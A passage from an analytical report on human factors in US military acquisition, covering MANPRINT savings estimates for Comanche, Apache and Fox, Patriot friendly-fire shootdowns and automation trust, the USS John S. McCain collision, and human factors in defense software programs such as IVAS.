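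Booher first divides the savings by $26.9 million, the MANPRINT spending planned for 1997 to 2006, and gets a return of 122 to 1. He then includes earlier design work, which raises the cost to $74.9 million and lowers the return to 43.9 to 1. But he also says that in any major program the Army would have spent nearly as much on the subjects MANPRINT covers, and that the Comanche differed in bringing them together. If so, the extra investment was close to zero and the ratios mean little.

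Booher writes in his summary that the Comanche "showed 91 lives saved", but this figure is also a projection. Safety analysts reviewed about nine years of accidents in the older helicopters, found 65 deaths that better design could have prevented, and estimated how many such deaths the Comanche would avoid over 20 years.

### What the cancellation changed

The Defense Department canceled the Comanche on February 23, 2004. According to Sikorsky Archives, the Army cited its combat experience in Afghanistan and Iraq and the need to prepare for counterinsurgency. The program had already been restructured five times. The planned fleet had fallen from 1,213 to 650 in 2002, and added requirements had raised the empty weight from 7,500 pounds to 9,300. Nothing in this history suggests that human factors caused the cancellation. General Richard Cody, who said he was probably the only general to have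 flown the Comanche, praised its flying characteristics on the day the program ended.

The Comanche savings depended on the Army operating a fleet for 20 years, but it never had one. It therefore saved nothing on operation and support, and the projected savings of $150 million from the blade and of 91 lives were not achieved either. The Army had still paid for the MANPRINT work. This doesn't make the work a mistake, since nobody in 1991 could have known there would be no fleet, but an estimate of long-term savings should allow for the chance that the product never reaches its users.

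The surviving evidence is about design, not how ordinary crews would have managed in the field. The Army changed what bidders offered by scoring human factors in their proposals, and soldiers at the plant shortened at least one approval from a year to a month. The crew analysis revealed a problem before anyone had built a cockpit. However, the full operational test with ordinary users, which the Army had planned for 2007, never took place, so the shorter target report and the lower workload were shown only in a design and its prototypes.

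### Two figures for Longbow Apache

The Longbow Apache, an upgraded Apache attack helicopter with a new radar, did reach the troops. The Army had good reason to want an aircraft that was easier to maintain. GAO's *Army's Apache Helicopter Has Proven Difficult to Support* (1990) reported that the original Apache was fully ready for its missions an average of 49 percent of the time in 1989.

In 1994 the contractor, McDonnell Douglas, studied the savings from its own MANPRINT team. The team had logged 161 problems, typically cases where a design broke a standard or a designer refused without good reason to make something easier to use. The company had solved 86 of them, judged that it could put a value on 80, and then analyzed five.

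| Change | Cost | Savings claimed | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller fairing in front of the wing | About $10,000 | Over $10 million | Debris entering an engine |
| Work platform at the rotor head | $568,000 | $4.58 million | Mechanics damaging parts by standing on them |
| New brackets beside the seats | Under $10,000 | $2.61 million | Seats failing to absorb a crash |
| Two components moved in the cockpit | $8,000 | About $300,000 | Calling a second mechanic to reach a pin |
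| Fasteners turned outward | About $4,000 | Over $76,000 | Removing neighboring units first |

These five changes account for the report's smaller Apache figure of $16.8 million, which is slightly less than the sum of their entries. Booher multiplied that figure by 16 to scale from five changes to 80, and got $268.8 million. He scaled the cost of the changes the same way, from $600,000 to $9.6 million, and added $2.7 million for the MANPRINT team, for a total of $12.3 million.

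This calculation is valid only if the five changes are typical of the 80. Booher writes that the company chose them to represent a wide range of effects, but a chart in the same report labels them "high payoff". The fairing alone accounts for more than half of the total. If the other 75 changes each saved about as much as the two smallest in the table, all 80 would save roughly $31 million, under 12 percent of Booher's figure.

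The $16.8 million is easier to defend. Even if the other 75 changes saved nothing, it is a return of about 5 to 1 on $3.3 million, the full cost of the team plus the five changes. It still depends on assumptions. For the rotor platform, the company estimated that mechanics would climb to the rotor head 92,000 times over the fleet's life and ruin an expensive part on 2 percent of those visits. Nobody measured the 2 percent, but the platform would pay for itself even if mechanics ruined the part on only one visit in 400.

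The company also assumed 800 aircraft flying 240 hours a year each. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* reports that 648 Apaches of the D and E models flew 113,734 hours in fiscal 2020, or about 176 hours each. The fleet therefore flew about 59 percent of the total hours assumed, and savings that depend on use would shrink in proportion. A wage above the assumed labor cost of $7 an hour, however, would make each saved hour worth more.

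Two of the most valuable fixes corrected mistakes introduced by the Longbow redesign. The original Apache's seats collapsed properly in a crash, but the new consoles got in their way. The redesign also added a fairing that could steer debris into the engine. The MANPRINT team deserves credit for finding both problems, but flight testers or safety engineers might have found them later, when they would have cost more to fix. In that case, the savings are the difference in repair cost, and counting the cost of a crash overstates them.

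Booher also credits the team with more than 160 critical design improvements, but that is the number of problems the team had logged. Barely half of them had a solution when the company did its study.

### How Fox failed its test and recovered

Managers of the Fox program cut the vehicle's crew before studying what the crew did. The Army wanted to reduce the crew from four to three, hand maintenance from contractors to soldiers and add equipment for detecting contamination at a distance, which gave fewer people more to do. The program's testing team expected automation to handle the extra work. The Army's independent evaluators disagreed after an operational test and rated the vehicle "unsuitable and ineffective". A redesign and a second full test would have cost more than the program had left.

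The program manager asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. Its specialists built a computer model of the vehicle's interior with human figures of different sizes, and used it to merge two crew stations into one at the rear. They checked that a woman in the smallest 5 percent could see and reach everything. Then they modeled the mission task by task, using times recorded in the failed test and workload ratings from experts. The new layout cut the predicted mission time by 22 minutes, or 12 percent. Because the model could supply some of the evidence, the Army needed a trial of only two or three weeks, with four-hour missions.

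The analyses took four months and cost about $60,000, and Booher puts the savings in testing costs at $2 to 4 million. This is the most believable of his three returns, because the manager would have had to find the money in the program's own budget within about a year. However, the $60,000 apparently doesn't include the new workstation. Booher also gives no results from the shorter trial, so the improvement he reports is the model's prediction.

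The Fox program was rescued after its test, so it is weak evidence for starting human factors work early and better evidence for having a test that a program can fail. Without the evaluators' verdict, the Army might have given a crew of three a vehicle that needed four.

On Crusader, the laboratory studied crew size before the Army had built the vehicles. In its model, crews of two took 6 percent longer than crews of three and made 80 percent more errors. Even four people could not reload the resupply vehicle by hand in the required time, so the designers needed an automatic loader. The Defense Department canceled Crusader, and later Comanche.

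### A comparison across programs

Booher chose programs that had applied MANPRINT and that he regarded as successes, so his report cannot show how often MANPRINT fails to save money. Algarín (2016), in *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, made a broader comparison using 546 documents from 16 major weapons programs, including the F-35 fighter and the Littoral Combat Ship. She measured the share of words in each document that related to HSI, then checked whether programs with higher shares had fewer cost overruns, delays and performance shortfalls.

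The results weakly favor HSI. Programs whose documents had more words about manpower, personnel and training tended to have fewer schedule breaches and, in GAO's assessments, fewer budget overruns and unit cost increases. But they were also more likely to spend more than they had requested for the year. Algarín accepted a looser standard of statistical significance than usual, and her models explained little of the variation between programs. She found no significant link between the word counts and performance shortfalls, where better design for operators should show most clearly.

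Her measure is also crude, because her list of HSI words includes "management", "operational" and "security", which appear in almost any defense document. A program could score well even if no one had watched a soldier use the equipment.

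## The Patriot missile and the USS John S. McCain

Like Booher's programs, the Patriot air defense missile had MANPRINT specialists. They had been assessing its human factors for about 18 years when its crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In 2017 ten sailors died when the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which touch screen controlled the steering. There is little sign that anyone did human factors work on the McCain's bridge before the Navy installed the screens.

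### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two soldiers monitor objects in the sky, shown as symbols on a screen. A computer classifies each object by how it flies and whether it answers an electronic identification signal, known as IFF (identification friend or foe). In semi-automatic mode, the computer fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

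*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought it reasonable to let a computer run the battle in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks. But Patriot covers the lower sky, which is more cluttered, so a computer can more easily mistake one object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

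Ballistic missiles changed this because they arrive too fast for a person to work through the steps of an interception. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to shoot at them, and in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was delighted with the results, and Hawley thinks its pride turned into complacency. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what researchers had learned about people and automation, and urged the officials who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. He says this had no effect. The paper was not published at the time, so this account rests mainly on his recollection, though he and two colleagues issued a report with the same title in 2005.

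The developers had also misjudged how crews used the machine. Patriot's computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In the last days of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers.

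### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply, so they fired in self-defense. The Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

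The symbol showed the computer's classification, and the crew had little to check it against. The Army had programmed the computer with broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The Tornado's equipment for the other mode had passed a ground check but had probably lost power in flight, and the cockpit warning might not have shown the fault.

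According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Neither explains the difference, but they may have started counting at different moments. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

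The shooting is often treated as a case of automation bias, which the training encouraged. But even a skeptical crew in the same van, with no IFF reply and a poor radio link, would have had little reason to doubt the symbol. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence. The case is better evidence that the Army had built trust in the computer into its procedures than that the two operators were careless.

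### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

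The new procedure had merged getting ready and firing, which the director still thought of as separate steps. A short task analysis would probably have exposed the problem by tracing what the launcher does after each order. The director's remaining chance was to destroy the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do so, which Hawley considered unfair and a product of hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command, which ran the war, found that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

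In another incident, a Patriot crew left its system running automatically and took cover, and the battery then targeted an American F-16, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army briefing that the magazine obtained recommended operating the system manually.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Patriot program's supporters had a strong case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, called Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success by the board's count, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board also thought crews would need a largely automatic system in a heavy missile attack.

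In the Iraq war, Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, a low error rate of roughly one per 20,000 flights. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. With the same flights and errors but 900 enemy missiles, the share would have been about 0.2 percent. An operator in Iraq therefore had far more reason to doubt an alarm than one facing a mass attack, but the crews' training and displays did not reflect this.

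The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share a picture of the sky, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The way Patriot operated was also poorly suited to the conditions, and the board wanted operators to have more control. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Government Executive that joint tests had revealed problems with identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s.

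Such problems have continued since that war. After a Navy cruiser shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, investigators found that key systems, including the network linking ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

### What MANPRINT had examined for 20 years

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, was worried by Patriot crews' lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation", and he asked the Army Research Laboratory how the crews had come to be this way. Hawley led the work. While his team was helping to test the Army's fixes, the official who represented Patriot's users asked how the specialists had missed these problems after more than 20 years of MANPRINT on the system.

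*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the program's assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s on. The early ones mostly examined controls, displays and symbols, and used questionnaires to collect experienced users' opinions. These methods are reasonable for a machine that people operate by hand. But Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors of a computer that did most of the work, and human factors specialists kept assessing the system in the same way.

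The Patriot assessments missed two big problems. Operators were losing the ability to supervise the system effectively, and the job now required much more expertise than the Army was giving them. According to Hawley, nobody paid much attention to what tasks automation would leave to the operators, whether people could do them, how the Army should train them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together. The developers knew from tests that the computer sometimes misclassified targets, but they assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. Hawley also notes that well-known failures elsewhere had raised similar issues, including the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the assessments mentioned neither.

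The Army had some evidence of problems like those of 2003 from earlier test results, but the MANPRINT specialists did not raise the alarm, and others dismissed the problems as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later. Most of them were never fixed. Hawley says the documents did not discuss the two big problems, but he can't be certain that his colleagues overlooked them completely. He is criticizing his own profession and employer, which makes his admission more credible than an outsider's accusation would be.

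He gives some reasons that have little to do with any one analyst's skill. The Army had divided MANPRINT into semi-independent areas, each with its own interests to protect, and did little to make them work together. Automation changed operators' work and therefore the training they needed, so the issue crossed several areas and nobody took charge of it. Army testers also classified soldiers' performance as a support issue, alongside maintenance, rather than as part of how well the weapon worked.

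### Skills that faded

According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot's control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". This was the judgment of experienced officers, and nobody had tested the same people before and after. The cause may have been narrow training as much as automation, but the two are connected, because automatic mode made it possible to run a battery with crews who rarely had to make sense of a confusing sky.

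Psychologists point out that people supervise an automatic system so that they can step in when it fails, but supervising gives them little practice at stepping in. Patriot crews practiced set drills instead, and the Army judged them ready if they performed the drills well. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to the key posts. An Army board of inquiry said that crews with so little training should not be in charge of such a lethal weapon.

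The board's criticism supports the argument that training was the main fault, and Hawley agrees that training is very important. But he thinks the design created much of the need for it. Patriot's developers expected automation to reduce the need for training. Instead, each upgrade made the system more complex and the operator's job harder, while the training stayed much the same.

### What the Army changed

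Hawley's team recommended redesigning the automation around effective human supervision and developing more expert crews. The Defense Science Board likewise wanted operators to control engagements and to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

The Army responded with a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, and a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. If the center worked, it would take over the decision to fire from the crew in the van and give those deciding a better picture of the airspace. It would have to work quickly, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond.

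Hawley's specialists evaluated the human side of the test. From the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, they watched the test unit's soldiers complete their scheduled training events without reaching the required level of skill. The training also neglected the soldiers' main task, fighting an air battle. During the test, friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. Testers rewrote some scenarios to suit the soldiers' abilities. Hawley argues that this kind of workaround makes a test "hollow", because a bad result could come from the equipment, the soldiers' poor preparation or both.

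Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided for. Yet the request to release it to units mostly left out the human problems, and the MANPRINT team came under what Hawley calls "enormous pressure" to support the release on the promise of later fixes. The rules made this easier. A program manager had to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults before the Army would release the equipment, but the independent evaluator believed it had no authority to require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

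Hawley saw improvements on the way, including the new center and exercises designed to make crews think. He called a training demonstration with one air defense unit a tentative first step. But he did not think the Army had learned the lesson yet, because he considered a lesson learned only once something changed. In 2017 he wrote that the Army still did not fully understand how different Patriot's conditions were from Safeguard's, and that he had become less optimistic about the safe use of highly automated weapons.

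### Touch screens on a destroyer's bridge

The Navy wanted to reduce the crew on the McCain. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors, and the new Integrated Bridge and Navigation System would allow as few as three to steer the ship, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica. Northrop Grumman won the first contract in July 2008, about six months after Congress made the secretary of defense responsible for coordinating HSI across weapons programs. The Navy told Congress that the system would need fewer sailors, reduce their workload and make navigation safer.

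The system replaced separate steering and propeller controls with touch screens. One component failed if it tracked more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some of them. Technicians sometimes turned off the touch screen so that an accidental tap could not move the rudder. The McCain got the system in 2016, and in August 2017 alone the system issued 63 alerts, most of them about steering and most quickly resolved. Because it was short of staff, the Navy had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board.

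The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the automated functions and often ran the system in backup manual mode. He knew two other captains who agreed that the automation was too complex for crowded waters. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision* reports that backup mode was also common on similar ships, although the written guidance named a computer-assisted mode as the normal one. Sanchez did not know about a disadvantage of backup mode, which is that one station can take control of steering by itself. The mode works this way so that sailors elsewhere can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge. In computer-assisted mode, two sailors have to act before steering can pass between stations.

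The Army had praised Patriot for 12 years, so it was fairly predictable that the missile system's operators would trust their computer too much. The captain of the McCain trusted his ship's bridge system too little, which was also fairly predictable after repeated false alarms.

### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

Early on August 21, 2017, the McCain was approaching the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The sailor at the helm, who had steered the ship alone only six times before, was struggling to control both direction and speed. Sanchez ordered him to keep steering and another sailor to take over the speed control at the next station, the lee helm. The crew had rarely practiced this.

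During the handover, steering control also went to the lee helm. All three sailors involved denied touching anything that could have transferred it, and the Navy never established who had. Investigators examined the system's logs and ruled out a malfunction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control without realizing it. Each screen showed which station was steering, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary print.

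The ship's two propellers were normally linked, or "ganged", so slowing one slowed both. But a sailor had to transfer control of them one at a time, which unlinked them. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept turning at about its old speed, and the ship swung left toward the oil tanker Alnic MC.

| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
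|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The helmsman calls out a loss of steering; the lee helm has control | The steering has failed |
| Soon after | Only the left propeller slows | Both propellers are slowing |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at the rear of the ship take control, and seconds later a sailor on the bridge takes it back | The red button on the bridge sends control to the rear |
| 5:23:27 | The rear station regains control | The rear station has control, which is now true |
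| 5:23:58 | The tanker hits the McCain | |

The McCain's steering worked throughout. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, the crew would have regained control and probably avoided the collision if they had pressed the red emergency button at the helm when they thought they had lost steering. But many sailors thought the button did the opposite of what it did. The captain looked at a gauge that showed the rudders pointing straight ahead and could not understand why his ship was turning.

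### The Navy's case, and the safety board's

The Navy's report attributes the collision primarily to the crew's complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedures, according to USNI News' summary in *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). Three senior officers had advised Sanchez to post extra crew before entering the busy waters, but he did not do so in time because he wanted his sailors to have another hour of sleep. Nobody on the bridge, including Sanchez, was properly trained to handle a steering failure on the new console.

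The independent investigators partly support the Navy. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow emergency procedures and the use of backup mode as contributing factors. One of its 27 findings is that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, but the probable cause does not mention the design. The NTSB also found that sailors on the bridge, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued.

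Poor training was a large part of the problem, and the Navy was as responsible for it as the crew. The chief petty officer who trained the sailors had received at most an hour of instruction himself. Sailors could qualify for the watch without showing that they could transfer the steering and engine controls between stations, according to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis. The Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and speed in backup mode, and it never mentioned the button that links the propellers, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The chief could not have taught his sailors this from the manual.

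The Navy punished Sanchez, the chief and the helmsman, and it removed five senior commanders, including four admirals. In 2019, Miller and colleagues could not find anyone who had faced consequences for developing or introducing the bridge system. Northrop Grumman defended the system, and a Navy spokesman said there was no single cause for the collision.

The Navy's actions after the collision suggest it did not think better training was enough. It improved the training and told destroyer captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had ordered. But it also decided to install physical throttles and simpler screens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones over seven years. The work was due to start in the summer of 2020, according to Professional Mariner. Sailors can easily see and feel when two levers are in different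 positions. The NTSB had found that nobody on the bridge was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. An officer who glanced at a pair of levers would have had a better chance of noticing that only one had moved.

### The review that the bridge system should have had

The McCain's propeller controls and the menus for transferring steering confused the crew. The NTSB found that neither met the Defense Department's existing human factors standards, according to Paradies (2019), writing for the accident-analysis company TapRooT.

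Neither the NTSB's 27 findings nor the investigation by Miller and colleagues mentions any human factors review that the system passed before the Navy installed it. The contractor or the Navy may have carried one out and filed it away, but any review either failed to notice that the controls did not meet the standard or did not stop the installation. The Navy's own review of its collisions that year said that designers tend to add automation to save money "without considering the effect to operators" who know the older equipment. The Fox program had made a similar mistake when it cut a vehicle's crew before studying their work, but an independent test caught it. The problems with the McCain's new system came to light mostly at sea, where sailors worked around them. The Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the bridge system until 2018.

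### Missing analysis and unused analysis

The Army's specialists appear to have done a good deal of analysis on Patriot, but much of it addressed the wrong questions, and the Army failed to act on the warnings it did receive. The specialists checked controls and displays but should also have examined how automation had changed the operator's job. For the McCain, the kind of check that Hawley considered too narrow for Patriot might have been enough. A reviewer applying the standard could have objected to the transfer menus, and one who watched tired sailors transfer control of the propellers in a simulator would probably have seen the propellers come unlinked.

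Ding traces both accidents to the way the military buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed list of requirements, and operators can comment only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. He contrasts this with the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, which an Air Force unit developed in repeated rounds. This explanation fits the McCain well but Patriot less well, because many Patriot users shared the developers' faith in automatic mode. Hawley warns that operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know", so their opinions can't replace measurements of their performance. Four cases are too few to show how often early operator involvement prevents accidents.

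Wartime pressure accounts for little of what went wrong. It explains why a crew fired within a minute and why the Army sent a battery to Kuwait before its communications equipment arrived. But the Army had 12 years between the two wars to address the problems its tests had shown. The McCain was on its way to a port visit, although its fleet was so busy that ships often lacked time for training and repairs.

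The Patriot case also shows a limit of a popular proposal to certify automated weapons before the military awards a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for this because it argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. Certification before purchase would have suited the McCain, whose flaws were in the design that the Navy bought. But Patriot might well have passed in 1984, when the Army's instructions told crews to leave automatic mode off. The danger grew later, through upgrades, a new kind of target and a change in what the Army taught its crews. Only a review repeated after each change could have caught it.

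## Ten military software programs and the cuts to independent testing

Patriot's upgrades came years apart. Software teams can now release a new version every few weeks, so a single study of a program's operators soon becomes outdated. Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, looked for signs of continuing human factors work in ten defense software programs. Seven are Army programs, partly because the Army publishes more about its software. They include AFATDS (artillery fire direction), DCGS-A (intelligence analysis), JBC-P (digital maps and messaging), TITAN (a ground station that processes targeting data), and IVAS (an augmented-reality headset). The Air Force programs include KRADOS, which is used to plan air operations.

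### How the ten programs scored

Ratanaphruks scored each program on five equally weighted dimensions and added the scores. Four dimensions cover how the government bought the software and how the contractor built it. A program could earn credit on these if its contract mentioned HSI, its requirements set targets for human performance, or its designers worked beside the programmers and met users regularly. The fifth dimension covers results, such as what official testers and GAO reported, whether people used the software willingly and how much training it took. All the evidence came from press releases, official reports and news articles.

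TITAN, KRADOS and IVAS (scored together with its successor) scored highest. They used the department's faster acquisition pathways and flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual procurement rules. DCGS-A and JBC-P scored among the lowest. Programs that began before 2020 generally did worse, and programs with high scores for buying and building the software tended to have better results.

Part of this pattern comes from the scoring method, which gave programs credit for using pathways and contracts that suit human factors work. The link between these scores and program results is more informative, but the same person scored both. Ten programs is also a very small sample, and the older ones have had more time to attract bad reviews, as Ratanaphruks acknowledges. The paper claims only associations, not causation. Ratanaphruks works for a consultancy that advises defense contractors, which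 is relevant because the paper compares types of contractor.

DCGS-A and AFATDS are the most useful pair to compare, since both are older Army programs. Analysts found DCGS-A so frustrating that they preferred commercial tools. The Army later brought in a vendor with a stronger software background and more modern methods, and Ratanaphruks judges that this substantially fixed the problems. AFATDS kept more traditional contractors but scored well on both development methods and results, which Ratanaphruks credits to the human factors specialists and soldiers who took part in its modernization. If that is right, a traditional contractor can build usable software when the program involves such people. But the two systems do different jobs, and software for calculating artillery fire may be easier to make usable than software for analyzing intelligence.

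### Why the rule often has little effect

Ratanaphruks gives three likely reasons why longstanding HSI policy is not followed consistently. The reasons come mostly from earlier literature, and the scores do not test them separately.

One reason human systems integration (HSI) work gets left out is that contracts often do not ask for it. A company that plans user interviews and repeated usability tests has to charge for them, so if the request for proposals gives no credit for them, a cheaper rival that leaves them out has the advantage. The Comanche competition avoided this by scoring bidders on MANPRINT. Programs also rarely make HSI a key performance parameter, so managers can treat it as optional.

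Timing is another problem. On the traditional pathway, managers look at human factors when a program reaches a formal review. If reviews are two years apart, a team that releases software monthly will put out about 24 versions between them. By then users may have built their own workarounds, and fixing an early mistake may mean retraining everyone.

Third, large defense contractors usually place the specialists in a systems engineering or safety department, where their job is to show that the product complies with a standard. Commercial software companies put designers and developers on the same team, because customers who dislike the product can leave. Soldiers can't cancel DCGS-A, though some reported using commercial tools alongside the official ones.

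AI companies have a commercial incentive to invest in human factors design for their chatbots, because users can switch to a rival. They have less incentive to do the same for the screens their own staff use to review an agent's alerts, because customers don't see those screens.

### Soldier-centered agile development

The Army's remedy for the timing problem is soldier-centered agile development. Agile teams build software in short cycles, and the Army's version adds regular "soldier touchpoints", events where soldiers use the latest version. Developers and human factors specialists watch where the soldiers hesitate or make mistakes, ask about workload and training, and use both to decide what to change next. If soldiers entering a fire mission keep missing one field, the team can move it and see whether the next group does better. The Army used this approach for version 7.0 of AFATDS and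 for Precision Fires Dismounted Block 2.

The Air Force's Kessel Run unit, whose software supported the 2021 Kabul airlift, worked similarly. According to MITRE's *Making the Defense Acquisition System More Warfighter-Centric* (2025), the unit gathered user feedback and rehearsed with dry runs. When the surge in flights slowed the software down, the unit fixed the problems within hours.

The department's software pathway requires regular contact with users, but the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found only 82 of more than 2,000 programs using it. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made it the preferred pathway for all software development in weapons and business systems. Even there, according to Ratanaphruks, the project manager can decide whether a program takes human factors seriously or treats it as an extra.

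### IVAS and the soldiers who tested it

Soldiers tried the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) early and often, but the Army still ended up with thousands of headsets it will not use. The headsets were supposed to show infantry soldiers maps, thermal images and the view through their weapon sights. The Army gave Microsoft the contract in November 2018 and planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

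Four months later, soldiers and marines tried the first version, a commercial HoloLens 2 headset with a thermal sensor. They navigated with it, cleared six rooms of virtual enemies, and rated it favorably in surveys, according to the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Army had no strategy for evaluating the headset. DOT&E recommended comparing platoons that wore it with a platoon that did not, against a capable opponent, to measure whether IVAS made soldiers more lethal, the program's purpose.

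In December 2020 the Pentagon authorized the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, on condition that it fix the problems found in testing. Trials in 2021 found enough faults that the Army postponed its main test from September 2021 to May 2022. The program had been asking soldiers whether they liked the headset without a clear standard for how much approval was enough. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) recommended that the program define clear measures of user acceptance before its next soldier event, the fifth.

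The main test finally compared IVAS with the soldiers' current equipment. Soldiers carried out two 72-hour company missions with IVAS and one with their current equipment, and fired on ranges with both. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the company accomplished its missions more successfully with its current equipment. When soldiers maneuvered in pairs on the live-fire range, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain or neck strain. Of those who felt discomfort, 80 percent felt it within three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s ‘mixed reality’ goggles left troops with headaches*, which cites a restricted report that Bloomberg obtained. Three missions are a small sample, but the shooting results and the soldiers' preferences also favored the current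 equipment.

The Army then began designing a new version, IVAS 1.2. In fiscal 2024 the program office ran its own events, including one with two infantry squads. DOT&E observed them but did not have to approve the plans, because they were not operational tests. The Army scheduled an independent assessment for April 2025. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, a newer defense technology company, and in April the Army agreed and canceled the assessment. According to DOT&E, the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS again. Seck, in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*, puts the investment at nearly $2 billion and cites GAO's finding that the headsets will stay in a warehouse.

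The Army renamed the program Soldier Borne Mission Command and in September 2025 awarded prototype contracts to Anduril for $159 million and Rivet for $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). In August 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Anduril had recently made headsets available for Army testing. Ratanaphruks had judged in April that the program appeared to be performing well, but conceded that its results score would probably have been lower before Anduril took over. Because the new headsets have had so little independent testing, that score is better evidence of the program's promise than of its performance.

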